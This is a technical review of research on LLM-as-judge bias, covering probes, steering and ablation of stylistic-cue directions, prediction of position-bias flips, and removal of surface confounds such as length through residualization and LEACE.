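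Of the seven cues, only verbosity and sentiment change the wording of the answer; the other five just add a string to it. Sentiment is the closest to formality. One original answer places a man on some moss in a forest. The favourable version says he is "situated" there and calls the trees "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", while the unfavourable version refers to "wretched, damp moss". The two versions differ in emotion at least as much as in formality, and neither uses casual language such as slang or contractions.

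The bandwagon note that praises the answer also lowered its score, so part of the 1.56-point drop may be a reaction to any note at the end of an answer. In the printed example, the two bandwagon notes differ only in the percentage, so the 1.10-point gap between their scores is a better estimate of how much the reviewers' supposed opinion affects the score. A neutral note, such as one that gives the date, would have been a useful control.

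The other judges also reacted more to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B. All seven judges date from 2024 and 2025, so these effect sizes may not hold for newer ones.

Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare the original and cued answers for every cue except prestige. The average ratings were all between 2.94 and 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges overreact, but the drops in the judges' scores may not be errors. The students saw both versions side by side and could check that the answer itself had not changed, while the judges saw one version at a time.

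The judges may also have had unusually little information besides the cue. The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges received the templates as printed, they had to rate answers such as "Therefore, the answer is (B)" without the text of option (B), and a note about reviewers would then be fairly informative. The drops might be smaller if the prompt included the question.

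### Detecting the cue

The easier of the study's two prediction tasks is distinguishing original answers from those with an unfavourable cue. Activation features for Llama-3.1-8B did this with an AUROC of 0.972 on a test set that included three benchmarks not used in training. Xu and colleagues pool all seven cues and give no separate figure for any of them.

The pooled figure still puts a limit on the separate ones. Each question contributes one version per cue, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the seven. If six cues had a perfect AUROC of 1, the seventh would have

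7 × 0.972 − 6 = 0.80.

The AUROC for emotional tone must therefore be at least 0.80, although emotional tone lowered the average score by only 0.07. This is the study's clearest evidence that a cue can be easy to detect but barely affect the score. The tone remains detectable because the judge has to process the words, whether or not they later affect the score. Increases and decreases in individual scores could also cancel out, so an average change near zero doesn't prove that the judge ignored tone in every answer.

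The AUROC of 0.972 is much weaker evidence that a probe can detect style. Five of the seven unfavourable cues leave a string such as "GPT-2:" or "citation needed" in the text. A keyword search would identify those five cues perfectly and rank the tone and length rewrites at chance, which gives a pooled AUROC of (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.86. To reach 0.972, the activation features need an average AUROC of at least 0.90 on tone and length. That is a good result, but a word count might match it, since the unfavourable verbosity cue makes answers shorter. The task excluded the scholarly rewrites because they were favourable, so it gives no estimate of how well a probe would detect formality.

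Xu and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 25. Original answers formed a tight cluster, and most cued answers lay far from it, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable. Three of the four cues on the map were notes at the end of the answer. A feature that responds to any such note, regardless of its content, would produce a similar map.

A probe trained to distinguish the favourable version of a note from the unfavourable one could not rely on the note's presence, because both texts in each training pair contain a version of it. The probe would still need to be tested on reworded notes.

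### What the directions represent

For the rest of the study, Xu and colleagues needed a cue direction for each cue at each layer. They estimated it only from pairs in which the cue had moved the judge's score by at least two points in the expected direction. They used six methods in two families:

- Three methods summarise how the activation changes from the original answer to the cued one. They are the mean change, the geometric median (which outliers affect less) and the first principal component.
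- Three methods look for a boundary between original answers and those cued answers whose activations lie unusually far from them. They are LDA, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, directions from the same family had cosines of 0.91 to 0.98 with each other. Directions from different families had cosines of 0.55 to 0.65, or angles of about 50 to 57 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero, so the directions from different families clearly have something in common, although they are not the same.

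Both families learned from the same selected pairs, in which the score had changed a lot, although Xu and colleagues argue that the families "converge on a common axis without sharing training signal". Suppose an unfavourable cue adds f to an activation and a lower score adds g, where f and g are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. If the score falls in 20% of all pairs, the average change over all pairs is f + 0.2g, and its cosine with f is 0.93. Over only the pairs in which the score fell, the average change is f + g, and its cosine with f is 0.45. Selecting those pairs moves the estimated direction away from the cue and towards the score, and every estimator trained on them will share this problem.

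Xu and colleagues defend selecting cases where the cue moved the score on the grounds that a cue that doesn't move it leaves no scoring failure to explain. This is reasonable for finding what accompanies scoring failures, but it is a poor way to find a direction for the cue itself, which should be the same whether or not the score moved. They also have some evidence that the directions capture more than the score. When they coloured the map of activations by score, the clusters did not line up with high and low scores. A more direct check would be whether the directions separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers that have no cue.

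Each cue also changes activations along more than one direction. Depending on the cue, the first principal component explains 39–47% of the variation in these changes, and the first five explain 84–89%. Representing a cue with a single direction is therefore a simplification, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Change with depth

A classifier separated cued from original answers with an AUROC of 0.89 at layer 5, 0.94 at layers 10 and 15, and 0.87 at layer 31, the last layer. But the cosine similarity between the LDA and logistic regression directions rose from 0.52 at layer 5 to 0.94 at layer 31. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the middle layers carry surface wording, which is easy to detect, and that a cleaner cue direction emerges later.

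The two methods may instead agree better in late layers because a low score is so prominent there. The last layers prepare the output, which here is the score, and the directions come from answers whose scores had fallen. Under either explanation, the middle layers look like a better place for a probe meant to detect a cue, and the late layers for one meant to predict the verdict.

### Predicting whether the score will fall

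The harder task is to predict whether a cue will cost an answer at least one point. Xu and colleagues compared a linear predictor with boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The linear predictor used only the position of the activation along the LDA and logistic regression directions at each layer. The trees could also use its distance from the cluster of original answers and its position along the directions in which those answers varied most. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

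| Predictor | Benchmarks used in training | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, cue directions only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees, all features | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the answer | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The trees probably did worse on unseen benchmarks because their additional features largely reflect what an answer is about, so a rule that works for maths answers may fail for questions about social bias. Trees that used only those content features fell from an AUROC of 0.87 in development to 0.79 on the whole test set. The trees' flexibility also seems to make them generalise less well, because trees restricted to the cue directions fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the linear predictor fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. The linear predictor still did better with five other choices of held-out benchmarks, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.73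 to 0.76 for the trees.

The predictor with an AUROC of 0.82 may only be detecting which cue is present, not which individual answers the judge will mark down. Suppose two cues are equally common, and one lowers the score of 80% of answers and the other of 10%. A predictor based only on which cue is present would have an AUROC of 0.85. The cues in Xu and colleagues' data differ almost this much, since the bandwagon note lowered scores by 1.56 points on average and emotional tone by 0.07. Xu and colleagues do not report the AUROC within each cue, which would show whether the predictor can also distinguish between answers with the same cue.

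The score itself is another simple predictor. The activation comes from the token just before the score, so it largely determines the score. An answer that is about to get 3 out of 10 is more likely to have lost points than one that is about to get 8. Anyone who runs the judge already has the score, and Xu and colleagues do not test how much the activations add to it.

The same gap affects *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which trained a probe to detect whether a hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Its labels came from comparing the probability of the suggested answer with and without the hint, which suits the question better than recording only whether a hint was present. But the probe used the activation at the answer letter, from which it could detect which option the model had chosen. A hint is more likely to have had an effect when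 the model chose the suggested option, so part of the probe's success may come from detecting that match.

#### The text baseline

Xu and colleagues say that the activations contain a much cleaner signal than the text, because GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of only about 0.63 over the whole test set. The comparison favors the activations. GPT-4o-mini read the cued answer without seeing the original, and estimated whether a judge would mark it down. It had no training examples, so it couldn't learn that Llama-3.1-8B's scores depend heavily on reviewers' opinions and very little on emotional tone, whereas the activation predictors had learned from thousands of this judge's scores.

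None of the baselines was a text classifier trained on the same labels. Logistic regression on word counts could have learned from a few hundred examples that "reviewers" goes with a lower score. A probe on the activations might well still have predicted scores better. When Choo and colleagues tested requests with misleading wording, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right about the misleading property 79% of the time, compared with 62% for trained classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. Nobody has measured how much probes improve on such classifiers in predicting judges' scores.

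### Steering the score

Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the directions also affect the score. The table shows how many points the scores of original answers moved when the model was steered along a cue's own direction, along the directions of other cues and along random directions of the same length. This movement is the smallest average shift that would turn one distribution of scores into the other. The second column gives the effect of putting the unfavourable cue in the text.

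| Cue | Cue in the text | Own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction moved the scores 6 to 11 times as far as random directions did. Xu and colleagues point out that comparison with random directions is a weak test, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to everything the judge represents, including whatever determines the score.

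Xu and colleagues therefore also swapped the directions. If all the directions simply represented "lower score", another cue's direction should work as well as the cue's own, but it had about 40–45% of the effect. They conclude that the cues share a common component and that each also has its own. The common component could still be a score direction. One could test this by steering along the average difference in activations between low-scoring and high-scoring answers that contain no cue.

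Random steering directions can consistently lower a judge's ratings. When Feldhus and colleagues replaced their steering directions in Gemma-3-12B with random ones of the same length, the expected rating fell in all 20 runs that transferred between rating tasks. A lower score can therefore result from general damage to the judge's computation. Most of Xu and colleagues' directions also lower the score, so the best evidence against general damage is the favourable refinement direction, which raised scores by 0.85 points, while random directions moved them by 0.14.

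Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the cues themselves did. The largest effect, 3.43 points for the bandwagon cue, came from steering at the last layer with a strength of about 76. At that layer the model has almost nothing left to compute except the output token, so the result shows that the direction affects which score the judge writes, but not how the judge gets from a note about reviewers to a score.

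The result at layer 15 is less dramatic but more informative. With a strength of only 5.7, the logistic regression direction for bandwagon moved the scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66 points that the note itself caused. The judge still had half of its layers to run, so later layers must have responded to the change. This fits the idea that the note works through a similar direction in the middle of the network, although the match in size could be a coincidence.

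Xu and colleagues subtracted the directions from cued answers and describe the scores as nearly restored, but the subtraction closed only 52–62% of the gap between the two distributions. It closed 45–54% when they estimated each direction on one part of the data and tested it on another. Asking a language model to neutralise the text closed 9–15%.

The repair was tested only on answers that had lost at least two points, so any direction that raises scores will seem to work. The missing test is to subtract the same direction from answers the judge had scored fairly, and check that their scores stay the same, as they should. The steering vectors in *Breaking the Mirror*, for example, stopped judges from unfairly preferring their own text in up to 97% of cases, but also made legitimate verdicts unstable.

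Xu and colleagues do not claim that the cue normally reaches the score by this route. They leave that question to path patching, which copies activations along individual connections inside the model to find which ones carry an effect.

### Predicting whether a verdict will flip

Judges that compare two answers sometimes change their choice when the answers swap places. Researchers usually find these cases by running every comparison twice. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict them from the first run alone. Answer order is not a stylistic cue, and every comparison has an order, so the task is only to predict whether swapping the answers changes the choice, not to detect whether a cue is present. This makes the study a useful companion to Xu and colleagues' harder task.

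Shaik and colleagues had four judges compare 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence from 0 to 100 and then a one-token verdict. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation just before the verdict. The researchers kept all variants of a question in the same split and chose the layer and the penalty using only the training data. On 100 of the pairs, swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. Repeating the first run exactly changed none, so the flips are not random variation between runs.

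The comparison can mislead because the judge's first verdict can help predict whether swapping the answers will flip it. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 40 of 100 pairs and decides on merit in the other 60, half of which have the better answer first. In the first run, it chooses the first answer 70 times, and 40 of those verdicts would flip after a swap. None of its 30 verdicts for the second answer would flip. Predicting a flip whenever the judge chose the first answer therefore gives an AUROC of 0.75 without any access to the activations.

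To deal with this, Shaik and colleagues included the judge's choice in their baseline, along with its stated confidence, the difference in length between the answers and how strongly the judge's output probabilities favoured one verdict. They also calculated an AUROC that compares flipping pairs with stable pairs only where the judge made the same choice for both.

| Judge | Pairs that flip | Probe | Baseline | Probe, same choice | Baseline, same choice |
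|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.490 |

The probe's best result, 0.850 for Qwen3-8B, fell to 0.785 among pairs with the same choice, so the choice accounted for part of that result. The probe still beat the baseline by 0.11 to 0.13 for every judge on this stricter measure. Without retraining, the probes had AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853 on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, another set of answers to open-ended questions.

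These controls are better than Xu and colleagues' because they include information from the judge's own output, but they leave out the text of the two answers and of the judge's reasoning. A verdict probably flips more often when the answers are close in quality, and a trained text classifier might recognise close pairs. The probe may therefore be detecting closeness or general uncertainty, neither of which is specific to order. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't cover every measure of difficulty, and they don't claim that the judges use what the probe detects.

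They did not steer the judges, so there is no evidence yet on how the probe's direction affects a verdict. They also did not test a rule for skipping the second run when the predicted risk is low, so nobody knows how many judgments the probe would save in practice. Users would still need to run a sample of comparisons in both orders to check the probe on new material.

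## Surveys of many judges: separating style from quality

Rewrites take work to produce and check, so experiments that use them tend to cover a few cues in a few judges. Surveys of dozens of judges usually rely on existing benchmarks, in which people have already chosen the better of two answers. The researchers train probes to detect the better answer, and style becomes a confound. For example, if people mostly chose the shorter answer in a benchmark, a probe can match their choices by detecting length.

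### Predicting verdicts from the text alone

Surface patterns can predict a judge's verdicts fairly well without access to its activations. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had judges read two solutions to a maths problem and decide whether both, neither or only one was correct. They then trained classifiers to predict four judges' verdicts from the text of the solutions. Logistic regression predicted 72–76% of verdicts correctly from word counts and 70–73% from sequences of 5 to 13 part-of-speech tags. The most common verdict, "both correct", made up 50–55% of the total, so the word-count classifiers were 19 to 25 points more accurate than always guessing it.

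Stephan and colleagues' result doesn't establish their conclusion that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning in the solutions. Wording also reflects how hard a problem is and which model solved it. Both correlate with correctness, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from wording. Each judge also compared 36 pairs of solutions per problem, in both orders. Unless all the judgments about a problem went into the same split, the classifiers could have recognised solutions from their training data. Later work adds human labels for the better answer and tests whether the judge's activations predict those labels when style can't be used to predict them.

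### Probes for the better answer

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave a model two answers followed by a sentence naming the better one. One version of the sentence ended in "Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2". They took the activation at the final token of each version, centred each set of activations to remove the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2", and subtracted one from the other. A logistic regression on these differences then predicted which answer people had preferred.

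On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, these probes had an F1 score of roughly 0.8, higher than that of the models' own verdicts. (F1 combines precision with the share of positive examples found, and 1 is perfect.) A version trained without labels, which used the first principal component of the differences, did about as well. It had no labels from which to learn that people favour a certain length, but that component could still reflect length.

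Maiya and colleagues controlled for answer position but not for length or formatting. Their best evidence that the probes detect more than style comes from LLMBar, a benchmark for judging whether answers follow instructions. Its adversarial subsets contain pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Probes trained only on the ordinary subsets did worse on the adversarial ones, but on all but one of these, their scores fell less than those of the judges' verdicts. Because these probes were not trained on adversarial labels, they could not have learned from them to favor the less polished answer.

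*JudgeBreak* (2026) extends the comparison to 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or untrained GPT-5.4 judge, and came first in 43 settings. On creative writing rated by experts, the probes were right 96% of the time and reward models 11–15%.

The second figure is a reason for caution about the first. A reward model that is right 11–15% of the time would be right 85–89% of the time if its choices were reversed. Some property that reward models score highly must therefore be strongly associated with the texts the experts disliked. If that property is stylistic, a probe trained on the experts' labels could score well by detecting it and counting it against a text.

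### Fifty judges on an adversarial benchmark

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the widest survey so far. It covers 14 datasets and 64 open-weight evaluators, which range from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Fifty of the evaluators are judges that write a verdict, nine are reward models, and five are large judges used only for scale checks. Eight of the datasets contain human preferences between pairs of answers, and the other six support narrower analyses.

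They trained two kinds of probe on the activations just before the verdict, averaging over both orders of the answers. The lens probe applies the judge's own output step early, at every layer, to get a provisional verdict from each. It then learns how much weight to give each layer, which takes 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. The activation probe is a logistic regression on the activations, after principal component analysis compresses them to 48 numbers.

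These are the average rates of agreement with the human labels on the adversarial part of LLMBar:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Judge's verdict, average of both orders | 0.456 |
| Choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Activation probe | 0.846 |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 0.610 |
| Activation probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
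| Activation probe, surface features removed, shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The verdicts were worse than chance, although the same judges had a median agreement of 0.89 on the easy part of LLMBar. Averaging over both answer orders lowered agreement further, because position bias had made some verdicts effectively random, which partly hid the judges' preference for longer answers.

Always choosing the shorter answer closes 34 of the 39 points between the averaged verdict and the activation probe, and does better than the lens probe. Most of the gap may therefore not reflect lost information about quality. The probes were trained on labels from this benchmark, where shorter answers usually win, while the judges had no such training. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the surface features from the activation probe's input to test whether it detects anything besides length.

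### Residualization

Their method, residualization, subtracts from each activation the part that measured surface features predict linearly. Let sᵢ be the list of surface features for example i, and hᵢ its activation. A linear regression chooses the constants a and B that minimise

Σ ‖hᵢ − a − Bsᵢ‖²,

and the probe receives the residual

rᵢ = hᵢ − a − Bsᵢ

instead of hᵢ. Suppose one entry of an activation equals twice the length of an answer, plus 1 if the answer is good. For four answers, the regression predicts 2.2 times the length:

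| Length | Quality | Entry | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Good | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Bad | 6 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | Good | 9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

No threshold on the original entry separates the good answers (5 and 9) from the bad ones (2 and 6), but a threshold of 0 on the residual does.

In this example, the regression also removes some of the effect of quality. The good answers are slightly longer on average, so it attributes part of their quality to length. Quality contributed 1 to the entry, but the average gap between good and bad answers in the residuals is 0.8. If the two longest answers were the good ones, the residuals would be 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. The gap would shrink to 0.2, and no threshold would separate the groups.

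This loss can matter because the content that makes an answer longer sometimes also makes it better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two other length corrections for reward models more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Removing the effect of length can also help. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Huang and colleagues raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points by residualizing the models' rewards on length.

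Residualization also leaves some style behind, because it removes only linear dependence on the features the researcher measured. An entry that is high for very short and very long answers but low for medium ones can therefore remain unchanged. Mukherjee and Sitaram used nine features: length, position, markdown, lists, code, headers, bold type, sentence length and digits. None of them measures formality, so a difference in tone between the better and worse answers could still help the probe.

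The removal step can itself leak information about the confound. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage*, and *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a case in which removing age, sex and education from the data slightly improved predictions, when it should have made them worse. The risk is greatest when the confounds correlate strongly with the target and there are many features. Length correlates strongly with the labels on LLMBar, but a linear probe should be less vulnerable than a flexible one, because its training residuals have no linear relationship with the measured features. The control with shuffled labels can't rule out such a leak, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and label.

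### What remained on LLMBar

After residualization, the activation probe's agreement fell from 0.846 to 0.686, leaving a little over half of its original lead over the shuffled control. The lens probe's agreement after residualization was 0.610. For all 50 judges, the residualized probe had higher agreement than its control, so something other than a linear effect of the nine features predicts the labels.

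Comparing the probe's 0.686 with the verdict's 0.456 is still unfair, because only the probe has had length removed. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested both on a length-balanced subset, in which the better answer is not systematically the shorter one. There, the probe's agreement with people was 0.684 and the averaged verdict's was 0.482. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score about 0.5 on such a subset, so length bias can't explain the probe's score, though it may explain most of the verdicts' failure.

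This is the study's best evidence that the activations contain information about quality that the verdict doesn't reflect. Balancing also controls for some nonlinear effects of length that a regression would miss, but it discards data. If the shorter answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, a balanced subset can keep at most 40 of the 100, and the 20 pairs in which the longer answer is better may be unusual in other ways. Balancing for length also doesn't control for formality.

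Length seems to be the main surface confound among those measured. Residualizing on length alone gave nearly the same result as residualizing on all nine features on the four benchmarks where both were compared. Even on RewardBench 2, where the nine features alone predict the human label 98% of the time, the residualized probe scored 8.6 points above its shuffled control.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the lens probe, without residualization, to label training data for a small model. On 80 held-out LLMBar pairs, the small model was 78.7% accurate when trained on the probe's labels, compared with 46.3% when trained on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% when trained on human labels. With 80 pairs, each of these figures has a standard error of four to six percentage points. Mukherjee and Sitaram present this as a practical benefit of recovering the preference signal. But always choosing the shorter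 answer is 79.9% accurate on the adversarial benchmark, so the small model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers.

### When does a probe help?

Training a probe requires labels, so it helps to know beforehand whether the probe will be more accurate than the judge's verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose predicting this with a surface-confound score, cf, which is the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human label from length alone. The score ignores every other surface feature, so a benchmark in which the better answers are all formal could still have a cf of 0.5.

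The table shows the averages for 50 judges on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | cf | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
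| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beat the one-order verdict on all eight datasets, by 11.7 points on average. Many of the judges are closely related, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also grouped them into 21 model families. The average gain was then 10.8 points and was positive in every family. The lens probe also beat the verdict averaged over both orders, which needs no labels, by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2. It gained at most about 5 points on the other datasets and was slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

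Across the eight benchmarks, cf had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark was left out, and it did not simply reflect weak judges. In a replication on the same benchmarks with a new random seed, cf from the first run had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the gains in the second. This shows that the result is stable on these benchmarks, but not that it will hold on others. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when cf is at least about 0.75, and advise rechecking this threshold elsewhere.

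A probe that detected only length would also produce this correlation, so the correlation is weaker evidence about quality than it appears. Such a probe's accuracy would equal cf, and its gain would be cf minus the accuracy of the verdict. Calculated from the figures in the table, this gain has a rank correlation of 0.93 with cf. It would be more informative to compare the gains of residualized probes, or gains on length-balanced subsets, across all eight benchmarks.

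The transfer results also suggest that the probes rely partly on surface features. A probe fitted on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse, apparently compared with the judges' verdicts. That would put its accuracy well below 50%, as expected if it had learned a surface rule that works in the opposite direction on RewardBench 2. Probes transferred somewhat better between judges. A probe fitted on 49 judges and applied to the fiftieth was 8 points more accurate than that judge's own verdicts on LLMBar, but slightly less accurate on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

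#### A benchmark where length hardly helps

Activations can contain information about preference even when cf is low. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied HH-RLHF, the benchmark with the lowest cf, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model that read the replies without judging them. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs chose the preferred reply 61.5% of the time. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a regression on length and the size of the activations was right 52.9% of the time, so simple length rules don't account for the probe's faint signal.

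An earlier version of the same paper had reported 95.2% accuracy for a more complex classifier. The test had always put the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging the classifier's scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. A linear probe's accuracy also fell from the original 84.5% after Kirin stopped the same pairs from contributing to both training and test data. Controlling for length would not have revealed either mistake.

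### Scoring one answer at a time

Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would not help when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, because there is no second answer that could win by being longer or coming first. They tested this on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 scores from each. These are the correlations with the human scores:

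| Dataset | Judges | Judge's score | Best layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

As predicted, the probes did no better than the judges' scores, but neither correlated usefully with the human scores. The probes couldn't show much advantage on a task where both methods failed, so the result only weakly supports the theory that surface confounding explains the gains.

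Style can also affect a single score, as the effect of length in Xu and colleagues' study showed. Probes can help with single scores for other reasons too. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that the probes in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* recovered useful information when the judge's output probabilities were poorly calibrated. They therefore present cf as a test for one source of error in the output, not for every case where a probe might help.

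### Removing length from the judge

Residualization changes a probe's input but not the judge's verdict. To change the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a linear probe in each judge to predict length, then ablated the probe's direction. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter responses, while agreement with the human labels did not change.

So removing the preference for length did not simply uncover good judgment. If a judge had been choosing mainly by length, removing that preference could leave its verdicts close to random. The information about quality that a probe can detect may have little or no effect on the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that a separate probe is needed to recover it. They claim that the information is decodable and that some directions influence the verdict, but they do not claim that the judges use the directions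 found by the quality probes.

Maiya and colleagues tested this last point more directly. They ablated the directions of their quality probes at every layer in five models and had the models judge MT-Bench again. F1 changed by −0.01 to 0.03. They take this as evidence that the judge does not use these directions as features, but note that several different directions may allow a probe to detect the better answer, so removing one may not be enough.

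Position bias was easier to trace to particular components. Ablating a small set of attention heads reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Copying activations from a run with the answers swapped began to flip verdicts about 58% of the way through the typical judge, but applying the judge's own output step to its activations revealed the verdict only after about 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because it comes from ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. The depth at which verdicts began to flip had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the verdict.

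### Surveys compared with rewrites

A survey of existing benchmarks can include far more judges, subjects and natural kinds of variation than an experiment with rewrites. Devbunova's crossed test of format used one model, while Mukherjee and Sitaram could check whether an effect held in 21 model families. A survey also uses answers as models wrote them, which avoids the unnatural combinations that rewriting can produce.

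Using a benchmark gives weaker control over what the probe detects, because the better answer may also be shorter, plainer or more direct. Residualization removes only the differences that were measured, and it sometimes removes real quality with them. A crossed design doesn't need this correction because it varies style and quality independently.

A researcher could combine the two methods by using a survey to find benchmarks where the residualized probe still beats the verdict, then rewriting a few hundred answer pairs from those benchmarks. Each answer would need a formal and an informal version of similar length, and human raters would check that the better answer remained better. If the probe still chose the better answer both when only that answer was formal and when only the worse one was, formality could not explain its success.

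## Removing the probe's direction: what ablation shows

If a judge relies on formality, its verdicts should change when formality disappears from its activations. Ablation is meant to test this by removing the probe's direction while the judge runs. The test works only if the direction represents formality and removing it also removes formality, and neither is guaranteed.

### Removing one direction

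As before, ablating a direction p of length 1 replaces an activation h by

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

Another name for this is null-space projection, because h′ lies in the set of vectors whose product with p is zero. With p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the product p·h is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so

h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08),

and p·h′ = 0. The component at right angles to p, along (0.8, −0.6), is 1.8 both before and after.

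In many reward models, the reward is a weighted sum of the final activation, r = u·h. Ablation at that point gives

r′ = r − (u·p)(p·h),

so it subtracts a fixed multiple of the probe's score from the reward. If the reward rises along the cue direction, texts with the cue lose reward, and if it falls along that direction, they gain. At earlier layers the effect is harder to predict. The remaining layers process the altered activation, and attention can bring the cue back from token positions that the researcher left unchanged.

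Ablation guarantees that the old probe can no longer separate any texts. It doesn't guarantee that a new probe would fail.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

*Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the projection. A researcher fits a classifier, projects out its direction, fits a new classifier to what remains, and continues until the newest classifier does no better than chance. For a cue with two values, each round removes one dimension.

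Removing a single direction may be enough if it is the right one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projected the difference of class means out of word vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the similarities between other words less. It works because the projection gives both classes the same mean, and no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

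*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the average squared distance each activation moves. For a cue with two values it reduces to

h′ = h − [q·(h − μ) / (q·δ)] δ, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and q = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The vector q points in the same direction as the LDA probe, so LEACE measures the cue with LDA and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the earlier two-entry LDA example, δ is (2, 1) and q points along (2, −1). LEACE then changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2.25, compared with 2.89 for projecting out δ while keeping the overall mean fixed.

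The method needs labels only for fitting, so it can run on new answers. If every text's label is known, an even smaller edit is possible. *LEACE* shows that this edit leaves the residual from a linear regression on the label, plus a constant. The residualization that Mukherjee and Sitaram used therefore has a similar guarantee for the features they measured.

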